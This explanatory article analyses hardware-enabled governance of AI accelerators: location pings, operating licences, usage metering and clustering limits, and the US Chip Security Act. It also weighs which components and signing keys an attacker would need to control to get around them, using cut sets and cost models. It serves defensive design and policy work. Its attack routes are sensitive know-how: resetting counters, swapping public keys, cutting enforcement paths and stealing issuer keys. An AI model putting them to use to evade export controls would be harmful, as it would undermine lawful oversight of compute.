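# Components an attacker must control to bypass hardware-enabled AI chip governance

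## The parts of an AI accelerator and the rules built into it

Hardware-enabled governance is the idea of building rules about the use of AI chips into the chips themselves or the equipment around them. These chips, called AI accelerators, are processors built for AI workloads, usually data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs). One rule might make an accelerator report which country it is in, while another might stop it from running without a current licence. Supporters mainly want to use such rules to enforce export controls in the nearer term and, later, to check whether AI developers comply with regulations or international agreements about training large models.

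The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but its officials have had no reliable way of knowing who holds a chip after export. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. A rule built into the hardware would travel with the chips, but the smuggler could open the machine and swap its parts. Anyone designing such a rule therefore has to decide which components belong inside a perimeter, a physical boundary within which the design prevents, detects or responds to tampering.

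### From the die outward

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the accelerator's circuits. Most of these circuits do the multiplications and additions of a neural network, or move data to and from the circuits that do. A small share make up the management processors, which start the chip, set its speed and check its code. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the die and hold a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and intermediate results. HBM loses its contents when the power goes off, so any lasting record a rule needs must be stored elsewhere. The package joins the die and the HBM into a single part. Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre accelerators have two dies in one package.

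The package sits on a board, which usually also carries the firmware flash, a memory chip that stores the accelerator's firmware. Firmware is the low-level code that runs before and beneath all other software. Voltage regulators on the board convert the server's power supply into the low, steady voltages that the die needs, and a clock source sets the timing. Every circuit on the die depends on the regulators and the clock source, including the circuits that do the security checks.

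A common type of server holds eight accelerators. Its host processor, an ordinary CPU, runs the operating system and the driver, which sends work to the accelerators. A second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), handles power, monitoring and firmware updates, and keeps running when the host is off. A network card connects the server to the rest of the data centre.

The interconnect is the set of links that join accelerators to each other, to the host and to the wider network. Links between accelerators are very fast inside a server or rack, where they often run through dedicated switch chips, and slower between racks. Training a large model divides the work among thousands of accelerators that repeatedly exchange results, so link speed limits how large a job a group of chips can do together.

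As a rough guide, the further a part lies from the die, the less an owner needs in order to reach it.

| Part | What a rule might depend on there | What the machine's owner needs for direct access |
|---|---|---|
| Die | Fixed start-up code, keys, the circuit that stops the computation | Laboratory work on an opened package |
| HBM | Weights and results of the current job | An opened package, or code already running on the accelerator |
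| Firmware flash | Firmware, stored settings, in some designs a licence record | An open server, or the ordinary update route |
| Voltage regulators and clock source | Steady power and timing | An open server |
| Host processor and driver | Delivery of commands, licences and reports | An administrator's login |
| BMC | Firmware updates and monitoring data | A login on the management network |
| Network card | Delivery and timing of outside messages | An administrator's login, or access to the cable |
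| Links between accelerators | The number of connected chips and the speed between them | Access to cables and switches, or to their settings |

### Signatures, start-up checks and attestation

Nearly every rule of this kind relies on digital signatures. The signer creates two matching numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a message *m*, written *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). Anyone with the public key can run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that message.

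A chip's public and private keys need different protection. A chip that checks other people's signatures, for example on a licence, needs only a public key. Reading that key doesn't help an attacker, but replacing it does, because the chip will then accept licences the attacker has signed. A chip that signs its own statements contains a private key, and an attacker who reads it can produce the chip's signature on any other machine.

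A valid signature does not show that a message is recent, so an attacker could record a signed reply and send it again later. The usual remedy is a nonce, a number used once. The requester picks a new random number for each request and rejects any reply that does not include that number in the signed content.

One-time fuses are tiny elements on the die that the manufacturer can switch once and no later command can reset. They hold only short values, such as a fingerprint of the manufacturer's public key, a secret unique to the device, or a version number.

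Secure boot, the start-up check that lets only approved firmware run, uses these fuses. When power comes on, the die first runs a small piece of read-only code, which loads the firmware from the flash, checks its signature against the public key that the fuses identify, and starts the firmware only if the check succeeds. The firmware can then check the next layer of code in the same way. Old firmware with a known flaw would still pass the signature check, so rollback protection stores a minimum version number, *v*min. The chip runs firmware only if its signature is valid and its version number is at least *v*min, which the manufacturer raises after fixing a serious flaw.

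The read-only code, the fuses and the circuits that use them form a small block called the root of trust. All later checks depend on it, and nothing in the chip checks it.

Secure boot controls what code a device runs, but it doesn't give an outsider evidence of what is running. Attestation provides that evidence through a signed statement by the device about its identity and the code or settings it is running. A verifier sends the device a nonce. The device computes fingerprints of the code it has loaded, then signs them and the nonce with its attestation key, a private key unique to that device. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions. Many processors pair attestation with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of the processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. CNAS's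 *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the fuller report that preceded the working paper, relies on TEEs for what it calls verification, in which an AI developer could prove how much computation or which dataset a training run used without handing over the data.

### Four kinds of rule

Location reporting usually works by ping. A server at a known place sends the accelerator a nonce, the accelerator signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time *t*. Because no signal travels faster than light, the distance *d* to the signer satisfies *d* ≤ *ct*/2, where *c* is about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply within 4 milliseconds puts the signer no more than 600 kilometres away, which excludes China if the server is in Singapore. A slow network increases this maximum distance but cannot make a distant signer look near. CNAS considers it an advantage that the method gives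 only a maximum distance, because the customer's precise location and workload stay private. The ping locates the key that signed the reply, so it locates the accelerator only if the key cannot leave it.

An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission without which the accelerator stops or slows down. The issuer, which is the manufacturer or a regulator, signs a message that names the chip and the terms, and the chip checks the signature before it runs at full speed. CNAS compares this to the product keys that unlock proprietary software. The issuer can withhold renewal in the two situations CNAS considers, which are when an owner acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement and when a user refuses a legally required verification. Enforcing the expiry date requires a clock that the owner cannot turn back.

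Usage metering counts the work an accelerator does. In the version CNAS calls "offline licensing", each licence covers a set amount of computation, and the chip slows or turns off once it has used that amount. This removes the need for a clock but adds a counter that the owner must not be able to reset.

Metering can also support reports about training runs, but a single meter provides little information. The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At a sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second, one accelerator would need 10¹¹ seconds to reach that threshold, and about 11,600 accelerators would need 100 days. To detect such a run, a regulator would have to add up signed counts from thousands of chips and know that no chip was missing.

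Limits on clustering leave each chip at full speed but restrict how many can work together. Under what CNAS calls bandwidth bottlenecking, an accelerator can communicate at high speed with only a certain number of others, and the exporter can adjust that number later as training methods change. A customer could still run models or train small ones, but could not use the chips together to train a frontier model. The enforcement point, the circuit or code that stops or limits the computation, is then at the links between chips instead of the arithmetic circuits. The flexHEG proposal would have a dedicated "guarantee processor" monitor each accelerator and apply such limits.

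### The security module as the general pattern

These rules differ in what they measure, but one architecture could serve them all. The January 2024 report from CNAS outlines it for data-centre AI chips. Each chip has a hardened security module that checks that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date and, where a licence applies, that the licence is current. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating.

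The module only ensures that the chip runs the approved firmware. That firmware enforces the detailed rules, for example by limiting certain uses or producing attestations, so a regulator could change the policy with an update and without changing the hardware. The issuer can also make security fixes compulsory by requiring a corrected version of the firmware when researchers find a flaw. A chip without the corrected version stops working.

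Licensing also helps enforce reporting rules. A location ping alone only provides information, and an owner can prevent it by unplugging the network cable. But if the next licence depends on a satisfactory ping, a chip that doesn't send one will stop working when its current licence expires.

A security perimeter has to protect three things that can fail separately. The first is the module's inputs, which are the firmware it measures, the licence it reads and the clock or counter it consults. The second is the module's own code and public key. The third is the path from its decision to the enforcement point. Even a perfect check offers little protection if the "block" signal crosses an exposed wire on the board, or if the accelerator can run without waiting for the decision.

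A module that can stop a chip could also be used against the chip's rightful owner, since anyone who steals the issuer's private key or finds a flaw in the module may be able to stop the chip too. CNAS concedes that bad designs exist and cites the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in back door that let officials read private data. It contrasts this with Apple's Secure Enclave, the module in iPhones and MacBooks that admits only legitimate firmware and operating systems while protecting the user's privacy. The Secure Enclave shows that a check at start-up need not expose the user's data. It does less to address the risk of owners losing the use of their chips, because a licence that must be renewed gives the issuer continuing power over a machine somebody else has paid for. An offline, metered licence reduces this problem because the owner knows in advance how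 much work the licence still allows.

### What exists and what is only proposed

Chips sold by AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the features needed for hardware-enabled governance, according to CNAS. Google remotely verifies that attackers have not compromised the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer games use a security chip called a trusted platform module to help prevent cheating. CNAS also says that some firms sell operating licences that let them switch off certain chip features remotely.

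Location reporting has come further on data-centre accelerators than the other three kinds of rule. Nvidia already offers Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool for servers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company would require the tool of "neocloud" providers (firms that rent out accelerators) outside the United States. Operating licences that stop an accelerator, meters that use up a licence and adjustable limits on clustering remain proposals, as far as public documents show. Nvidia publicly opposes some of these measures, and its slogan includes the words "No kill switches", as quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*.

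Makers do not typically design the commercial versions of existing features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and CNAS treats this as the main technical problem. It suggests a staged approach. Firmware updates could quickly bring an early form of licensing to exported chips. Tamper-evident hardware, which shows lasting signs of intrusion, would come next and would suit places that inspectors can visit occasionally. Full tamper-proofing would follow in later generations and reduce the need for visits. In January 2024, the think tank estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security. It made that estimate before anyone had built such security, and it assumed the firms would be willing to do the work.

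### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act comes closest to requiring any of this, but it was not yet law as of 4 December 2026. Its sponsors are trying to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The Senate's version already contained the measure in November, and the Trump administration had commented on the chip measures without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to include the Act in the final package, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Negotiators had not released the final text, and Congress still had to pass it. Enactment looks likely because Congress has passed a defence bill every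 year for half a century.

The Act has become considerably less strict since it was introduced. The original text, in the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that the bill would also have had the government assess additional mechanisms, including ones that verify a chip's workload, slow the chip down or disable it.

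On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*. The new version did not require location-tracking technology or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), which drew on a Bloomberg report. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms and estimates that the extra work would occupy the equivalent of ten full-time employees.

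A detailed later version is the one that Representative Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who leads the effort in the House, offered for the defence bill in June. Under the text of Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Commerce would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered data-centre chips sent abroad, and any of these would count:

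- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site
- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another reliable entity that it can account for all the chips
- ping-based location verification through a trusted server, using secure software or firmware
- other methods that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

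In the bill, "attestation" means a company's statement, backed by legal penalties, and does not involve a chip signing anything.

This version of the Act requires exporters to be able to tell whether a chip has been diverted, but does not require anyone to disable it. The section may not be construed as directing Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. This clause does not ban kill switches, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, presents it as an explicit ban. A manufacturer could still build a kill switch, and Commerce's other powers under export-control law are unchanged.

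Even electronic tracking is optional, so some press summaries are misleading. A Reuters story in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, says the bill requires chipmakers to track the location of their processors. Eastland describes a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which is closer to the June text, and her sources said the bills changed only minimally in the final negotiations. The choice between tracking and monitoring matters in practice. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a dishonest customer could prepare for them. The Malaysian case supports her objection, because the chips were in place for the inspectors and were moved out afterwards.

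Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether the ping is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* interview, reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Its later decision to impose Fleet Intelligence on foreign customers makes Foster's account easier to believe, at least for ordinary tracking. Neither side's statement establishes whether the tracking would still work if a chip's owner tried to defeat it.

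The June text would require little of the perimeter at first. A firm could comply through audits and paperwork, or through a ping that relies on software, firmware and keys already in its products. The definition of covered chips also leaves out ordinary CPUs and network switch chips, although a limit on clustering might well depend on the switches. But within two years of enactment, and then annually for three years, Commerce would have to study ways to prevent tampering and estimate what it would cost an adversary to defeat them at scale. It could then require stronger mechanisms up to two years after completing an assessment.

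## Stating the promise and the attacker it must withstand

Estimating the cost of defeating a rule requires first knowing exactly what the rule promises and whom it has to stop. The promise "No owner can run this accelerator past its licence without the regulator learning of it within a month" is testable because it specifies an action, an attacker and a deadline, whereas "This chip is secure" is too vague to test.

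### Measure, decide, enforce, report

A rule built into an accelerator usually works in four steps. The chip measures something, decides whether the rule allows it, enforces the decision and reports the result. For example, a licence might cover *L* = 10²¹ operations, about 12 days' work for one accelerator at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Step | What the chip does under this licence | What an attacker gains by controlling the step |
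|---|---|---|
| Measure | Counts the operations done so far, *n* | A count that is too low |
| Decide | Compares *n* with *L* | Permission to continue after *n* has passed *L* |
| Enforce | Slows or stops the arithmetic circuits when *n* reaches *L* | Full speed whatever the decision |
| Report | Signs *n* and a nonce with the attestation key | A valid signature on any number |

An owner who wants more computation than the licence allows will attack either the deciding step, for example by replacing the public key used to check licences, or the enforcing step, by cutting the path from the check to the arithmetic circuits. Neither change affects the attestation key, so the chip will keep signing truthful reports that *n* has passed *L*.

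An attacker needs different components to deceive the regulator than to exceed the limit *L*. The owner can sign any value of *n* with a copy of the attestation key, but the accelerator still stops at *L*. A designer who wants to protect both the limit and the reports must therefore enclose both the licence check and the attestation key.

Both promises depend on the counter, so an attacker who can reset it gets both extra computation and a false report. Current accelerators already count operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes these counters as the weakest basis for metering against an adversary. Firmware can access them, and chipmakers intended them for debugging.

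Some technologies cover only part of the chain. Petrie and Aarne's technical report on the flexHEG proposal, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), discusses software that runs in a TEE and records how a developer trained a model. The TEE makes the records harder to falsify, but the developer can still run other software that keeps no records, so this approach can't enforce a limit. Petrie and Aarne suggest making licence renewal depend on these records, as it could depend on a location ping. A forger could then also lift the limit by using false records to obtain genuine licences.

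### Covert and overt attackers

CNAS divides the settings where chips with hardware-enabled governance may operate into minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) defines these contexts by how much attackers will spend and how much they mind being discovered. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very large sums and do not care whether they are discovered.

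Petrie and Aarne describe four more specific scenarios in an appendix on threat models.

| Scenario | Attacker | Resources and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | An AI developer that must stay hidden | A few trusted employees, since others might report the cheating, and a few chips that it could pass off as lost |
| Treaty verification | A state that must stay hidden | Perhaps hundreds of specialists, working under the threat of random inspections and foreign intelligence |
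| Treaty enforcement | A state that may break the treaty openly | Perhaps thousands of experts, who could apply a successful attack to many accelerators |
| Protection of AI systems | An outside thief or a rogue employee | One compromised device may be enough to steal a model's weights |

Their example of domestic cheating is Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in modifications that let cars pass emissions tests they should have failed. The risk of whistleblowers evidently does not always keep a conspiracy small. For treaties, they add that a state subject to verification may also help design or manufacture the hardware, and could use that role to introduce subtle weaknesses.

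The smuggler in Malaysia does not fit neatly into any of the four scenarios. He was a covert attacker while the chips were in a data centre that inspectors could visit. Once the chips were in China, their new owner had little reason to hide any tampering, because no American inspector would open the machines. An export control problem can therefore change from covertly to openly adversarial when the chips cross a border.

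In the first three scenarios the attacker owns or operates the machine, or at least has a tenant's access to it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists this among the main obstacles to trusting security features on chips, because whoever controls a chip's surroundings has more ways to attack it. It proposes monitoring the site with measures such as tamper-evident cameras and designing the digital side securely. A data-centre chip that protects customers from outside attackers may not withstand attacks by the customers themselves.

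### Tamper evidence and tamper response

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) distinguishes tamper evidence, which only helps an inspector detect tampering afterwards, from tamper responsiveness, which triggers an automatic reaction. That reaction can range from erasing stored secrets to permanent self-destruction.

Petrie and Aarne hold that tamper evidence is sufficient for verification. A verifier wants to know whether a claim about past use is true, and a broken seal gives the verifier reason to distrust that chip's reports and investigate. The owner still has a working chip, but an attacker who needed to avoid detection has failed.

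The reasoning draws on a model of covert adversaries by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies it to rival states. If *q* is the probability of detection, *K* the cost to the cheater of detection and *G* the expected gain from cheating, the model predicts deterrence when

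*q* × *K* > *G*

Defending against a covert attacker takes far fewer resources than defending against an open one. A covert attacker must avoid notice every time, so random checks need to catch it only once, whereas an open attacker can keep trying until it succeeds.

Random inspection works better the more chips the attacker needs to tamper with. Suppose a data centre holds 10,000 accelerators and inspectors examine 50 at random, with seals that always show tampering. If the owner has opened 1,000 of the chips, the inspectors have about a 99.5% chance of finding at least one. If the owner has opened only ten, the chance falls to about 5%, and the penalty would have to be more than 20 times the gain to deter tampering. Ten accelerators would add almost nothing to a large training run, but they could be enough to steal a model's weights or learn how to attack the other chips.

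Seals also fail. Petrie and Aarne note that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War designs, but they think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing, especially with cameras running around the clock. Cankaya points out that a state can rehearse on a replica until an attack works reliably, so its first attempt on the real system may be a good one. Cankaya adds that detecting an anomaly doesn't establish its cause, so an owner can blame a fault. That excuse would often be believable. Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model, on 16,000 accelerators, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware issues. Parties to an agreement would need to know the normal rate of false alarms and settle in advance how to investigate an alarm.

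Tamper evidence does not work for a promise about future use. If a state promises that its accelerators will run only with a valid licence and then openly breaks that promise, marks on the enclosures will only confirm a known violation, and the state will still have the computing power. Petrie and Aarne therefore require a tamper-responsive enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can reach the protected logic or extract the keys.

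A chip that holds secrets must respond to tampering as it happens, even when the attacker is covert. Finding out a month later that someone opened the chip does not recover stolen weights, and the attacker could have used a stolen attestation key to sign false reports in the meantime. The chip should erase its data and keys, and Petrie and Aarne add that the outside world must learn of the tampering so that nobody trusts that chip again. One way is for each accelerator to send a frequent "all OK" signal and for inspectors to investigate any accelerator that stops sending it.

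Tamper response has more drawbacks than a seal. The sensors need a battery so they keep working when someone disconnects the power, and a false alarm may destroy an expensive chip. An accelerator also gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat and exchanges data through very fast links, so coolant and cables have to cross the protected boundary. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* reports limited evidence that tamper-proofing has succeeded in practice.

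A physically unclonable function (PUF) is an intermediate option that derives a secret key from tiny physical irregularities in a device, such as the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall. Breaking the wall changes the measurements and destroys the key, so the chip can no longer sign reports. This protection needs no battery, but regenerating the key may take seconds, while active sensors can react in milliseconds. Losing the key also doesn't stop an accelerator from computing unless it needs that key to work.

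### Minimal cut sets

Fault-tree analysis, which engineers use to work out how a plant or an aircraft can fail, helps decide what to enclose. The analyst starts with the failure to avoid and works back to the combinations of component failures that would cause it. For a security problem, the analyst replaces "this component fails" with "the attacker controls this component". A group of components is a cut set if an attacker who controls every component in it can break the promise. It is minimal if the attacker needs every component in it.

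Take a device with four components, A, B, C and D. Suppose an attacker can break its promise by controlling A alone, or by controlling B together with either C or D:

promise broken = A or (B and C) or (B and D)

The minimal cut sets are {A}, {B, C} and {B, D}. Controlling A and B also breaks the promise, but {A, B} is not minimal because controlling A alone is enough. A designer can use the minimal cut sets to compare possible perimeters.

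| Components inside the perimeter | Minimal cut set left entirely outside | Does the perimeter suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, D | {A} | No |
| A, C | {B, D} | No |
| A, B | None | Yes |
| A, C, D | None | Yes |

A perimeter suffices only if it securely holds at least one member of every minimal cut set. Every successful attack requires control of every member of some minimal cut set, so a perimeter that holds one member of each always denies the attacker a component the attack needs. If even one minimal cut set lies entirely outside the perimeter, the attacker can control all its members and break the promise. Enclosing more components is not necessarily better. In the example, a perimeter around A and B succeeds, but one around B, C and D fails even though it covers three-quarters of the device.

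A list of minimal cut sets applies to only one promise and one type of attacker. Suppose inspectors regularly check a seal, S, that shows any interference with the four components. A covert attacker must also defeat the seal, so the minimal cut sets become {A, S}, {B, C, S} and {B, D, S}. A seal that this attacker cannot defeat would satisfy the rule alone. An overt attacker can ignore S, so the original sets, {A}, {B, C} and {B, D}, still apply.

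The word "securely" is the hardest part of the rule to satisfy. Petrie and Aarne list six types of attack:

- exploiting flaws in firmware
- exploiting mistakes in how the designers specified the rule
- physically tampering with components
- using back doors that someone inserted during design or manufacture
- secretly rearranging clusters, for example by bridging two that are supposed to be separate
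- attacking the systems that authorise the devices, for example by stealing their keys

A physical enclosure around the accelerator directly protects only against physical tampering. An attacker who finds a firmware flaw can take over an enclosed component through its ordinary data connection without breaching the enclosure, so a component inside the perimeter is not necessarily secure.

Shared weaknesses also make cut sets smaller than they look. If B and C run the same faulty firmware, one flaw may give the attacker both, so a set that appeared to require two attacks requires only one. The analyst should treat anything that several components share as a separate component. The issuer's private key is an obvious candidate, because anyone who steals it can write valid licences for every chip. The key is kept outside the chip, so no perimeter around the chip protects it. The method also doesn't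 reveal attacks that the analyst has not thought of.

### What an unlocked chip costs

Enclosing a component usually makes it expensive, but not impossible, to control, and a sensible attacker will choose the cheapest cut set. Suppose the work on each chip costs $9,000 for A, $500 for B, $1,500 for C and $3,000 for D. (All costs here are invented.) The cheapest cut set is B and C, at $2,000. If an enclosure raises the cost of B to $20,000, the attacker switches to A at $9,000, and spending more to protect B achieves nothing until A is better protected too.

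The June text of the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department estimate what it would cost an adversary to defeat a mechanism at scale. A simple model for that estimate is

cost per unlocked chip = (*F*/*N* + *c* + *p*)/*y*

where *F* is the one-off cost of the research, *N* the number of chips attempted, *c* the cost of the work on each chip, *p* the price of a chip and *y* the fraction of attempts that succeed. Dividing by *y* charges the failures to the successes, on the assumption that a failed attempt ruins the chip. The inputs below are invented as well, with *p* = $30,000 throughout.

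| Case | *F* | *N* | *c* | *y* | Cost per unlocked chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large operation | $50 million | 10,000 | $2,000 | 0.8 | $46,250 |
| Small operation | $50 million | 100 | $2,000 | 0.8 | $665,000 |
| Large, research twice as expensive | $100 million | 10,000 | $2,000 | 0.8 | $52,500 |
| Large, B enclosed as above | $50 million | 10,000 | $9,000 | 0.8 | $55,000 |
| Large, half as many successes | $50 million | 10,000 | $2,000 | 0.4 | $92,500 |
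| Large, one flaw that unlocks every chip remotely | $50 million | 10,000 | $0 | 1 | $35,000 |

The small operation pays more than 14 times as much per chip as the large one for the same attack. Expensive research deters someone who wants 100 chips, but someone who wants 10,000 can spread the cost. Doubling *F* adds only $6,250 per chip for the large operation, while halving *y* doubles the whole cost. Tamper response is therefore a better defence against attacks on a fleet than raising the cost of research, because each failed attempt destroys a $30,000 chip. An owner who has already paid for the chips compares the benefit of unlocking them with the extra cost, which is $16,250 per chip for the large operation.

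The size of an enclosure affects *c*. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosing a whole server tray or rack, which would be quicker to design, but they warn that an attacker could then reach many accelerators by opening one enclosure. If a rack holds 72 accelerators, a $144,000 break-in costs $2,000 per chip.

The model does not account for time. Petrie and Aarne say the feasibility of scaling up a hardware attack depends on the success rate, the equipment available, and the time and cost of each modification. A workshop that could modify ten chips a day would need 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years, to modify 10,000. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that an accelerator generation stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. A slow attack could therefore succeed on every chip but deliver much of the fleet after it had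 stopped being useful for that work.

On the defender's side, Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level political support. On a $30,000 chip, 5% is $1,500, but it is unknown how much $1,500 would increase *c*. Petrie and Aarne believe that nation states can probably compromise the best enclosures available today, but say it is difficult to estimate the cost per device of doing so, which is the number a designer would most like to have.

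### Whether one flaw is enough

In an April essay, Rohlf (2024) likens hardware-enabled governance to the copy protection on digital media and argues that designers should assume an adversary will find and exploit any flaw. Apple's Secure Enclave, which CNAS cites as a good precedent, has largely held up against attacks in recent years. But Rohlf expects attackers to invest much more in defeating an export-control mechanism than in breaking into an iPhone, because far more is at stake. Rohlf concludes that the implementation must be nearly perfect to have long-term value, and that fixing it later will be difficult because the adversary will have the hardware.

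Some supporters of the technology have set a similarly strict standard. The first requirement in the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), published on AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, is that there should be no workable way around the check, even for an attacker with advanced skills in physical tampering.

The following year, Petrie and Aarne proposed a lower standard, under which a system is secure enough if circumventing it isn't worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. They would add inspections, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers to the technical protections. Their precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations harder through impromptu inspections. The convention is a poor example because it has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it. Ansari also argues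 for tamper-evident assurance over absolute tamper-proofing, but uses a better comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites and check seals.

Each side is right about a different attacker. Detectability protects against a covert attacker whose chips inspectors can reach, but not against a state that has smuggled its chips beyond their reach, which is the case Rohlf has in mind. Against such a state, only the cost of circumvention matters, and a single software flaw can nearly eliminate that cost. In the last row of the table, the attacker pays $35,000 for a chip that would have cost $30,000 without restrictions. Spread over a million chips, the extra cost would be $50 each.

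Rohlf's own examples suggest that a designer should aim to make each additional chip expensive to attack. A programming flaw present in every chip would be very cheap to exploit repeatedly, whereas extracting a different PUF key from each chip with custom hardware could cost much more. For a mechanism to be useful, according to the essay, an attacker's costs should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. Petrie and Aarne could accept that condition, since the cost of each modification is central to their account of attacks on a fleet.

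Designers can increase the work an attacker must do on each chip by using many off-switches instead of one. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) argues for building off-switches into chips to protect against theft and diversion. Ansari describes such a design, in which thousands of small security blocks each check the licence and control some of the chip's essential logic. With fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100. An attacker working on the silicon would have to defeat many blocks on every chip, although Ansari notes that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface with no single boundary around them. A mistake in their shared logic could still let an attacker defeat them all at once.

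CNAS's proposed compulsory updates only partly address Rohlf's point about repairs, because they can be enforced only on chips where the check still works. If an attacker has already bypassed a chip's check, the chip can run without the update. If the flaw is in the silicon, an update may not be able to fix it, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that the remedy could involve replacing millions of expensive chips.

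Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon, if ever, achieve full anti-tamper assurance against a highly capable adversary, and would instead guard the machines with cameras, sensors or vetted staff. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a version of the same draft on the forum LessWrong, adds that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. These measures can protect only sites that the verifier knows about. A commenter objected that the parties would still need a trusted way to track chips, and the author agreed.

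Chips without the mechanism leave a similar gap. Rohlf points out that an adversary will use any sufficiently powerful GPUs that lack it, and that China signalled plans to start more than 18 semiconductor projects in 2024. The price of the best unrestricted alternative therefore limits how much protection is worth building. No one will spend $46,250 on an unlocked chip if an equivalent unrestricted chip sells for $40,000.

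## Finding the keys and the root of trust

An attacker who holds the right key doesn't need to break into an accelerator, because a licence or report forged with that key passes the same checks as a genuine one. Some of these keys are inside the chip, while others belong to the manufacturer or the regulator and may be on another continent.

### The keys and who holds them

A governed accelerator can depend on seven kinds of secret key.

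| Key | Holder | Location | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device attestation key | The accelerator | On the die | Sign false reports in one device's name |
| Device-certificate key | The manufacturer | A secure signing machine linked to the factory | Certify devices that do not exist |
| Firmware-signing key | The manufacturer | The manufacturer's premises | Sign firmware that ignores the rules, for every chip that trusts the key |
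| Reference-list key | The manufacturer | The manufacturer's premises | Add altered firmware to the list that verifiers treat as approved |
| Licence-signing key | The manufacturer or a regulator | The issuer's premises | Issue licences to every chip that trusts the key |
| Rule-update keys | Parties to an agreement | Each party's premises | Change the rules, together with enough of the other keys |
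| Session keys | The accelerator and whatever it is connected to | On the die and at the other end, briefly | Read or alter the traffic on one connection |

The rule-update keys come from Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG proposal, in which a device would accept a new rule only if enough parties, named in advance, had approved it. Session keys are the least serious to lose, because the accelerator makes new ones for each connection.

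Each signing key has a matching public key that an attacker must not be able to replace. The accelerator stores the public keys for firmware and licences, but the verifier stores the manufacturer's root public key, which it uses to check device certificates. An attacker who replaced the verifier's copy could pass off an ordinary computer as an accelerator without touching a chip, so the regulator's office needs protection too.

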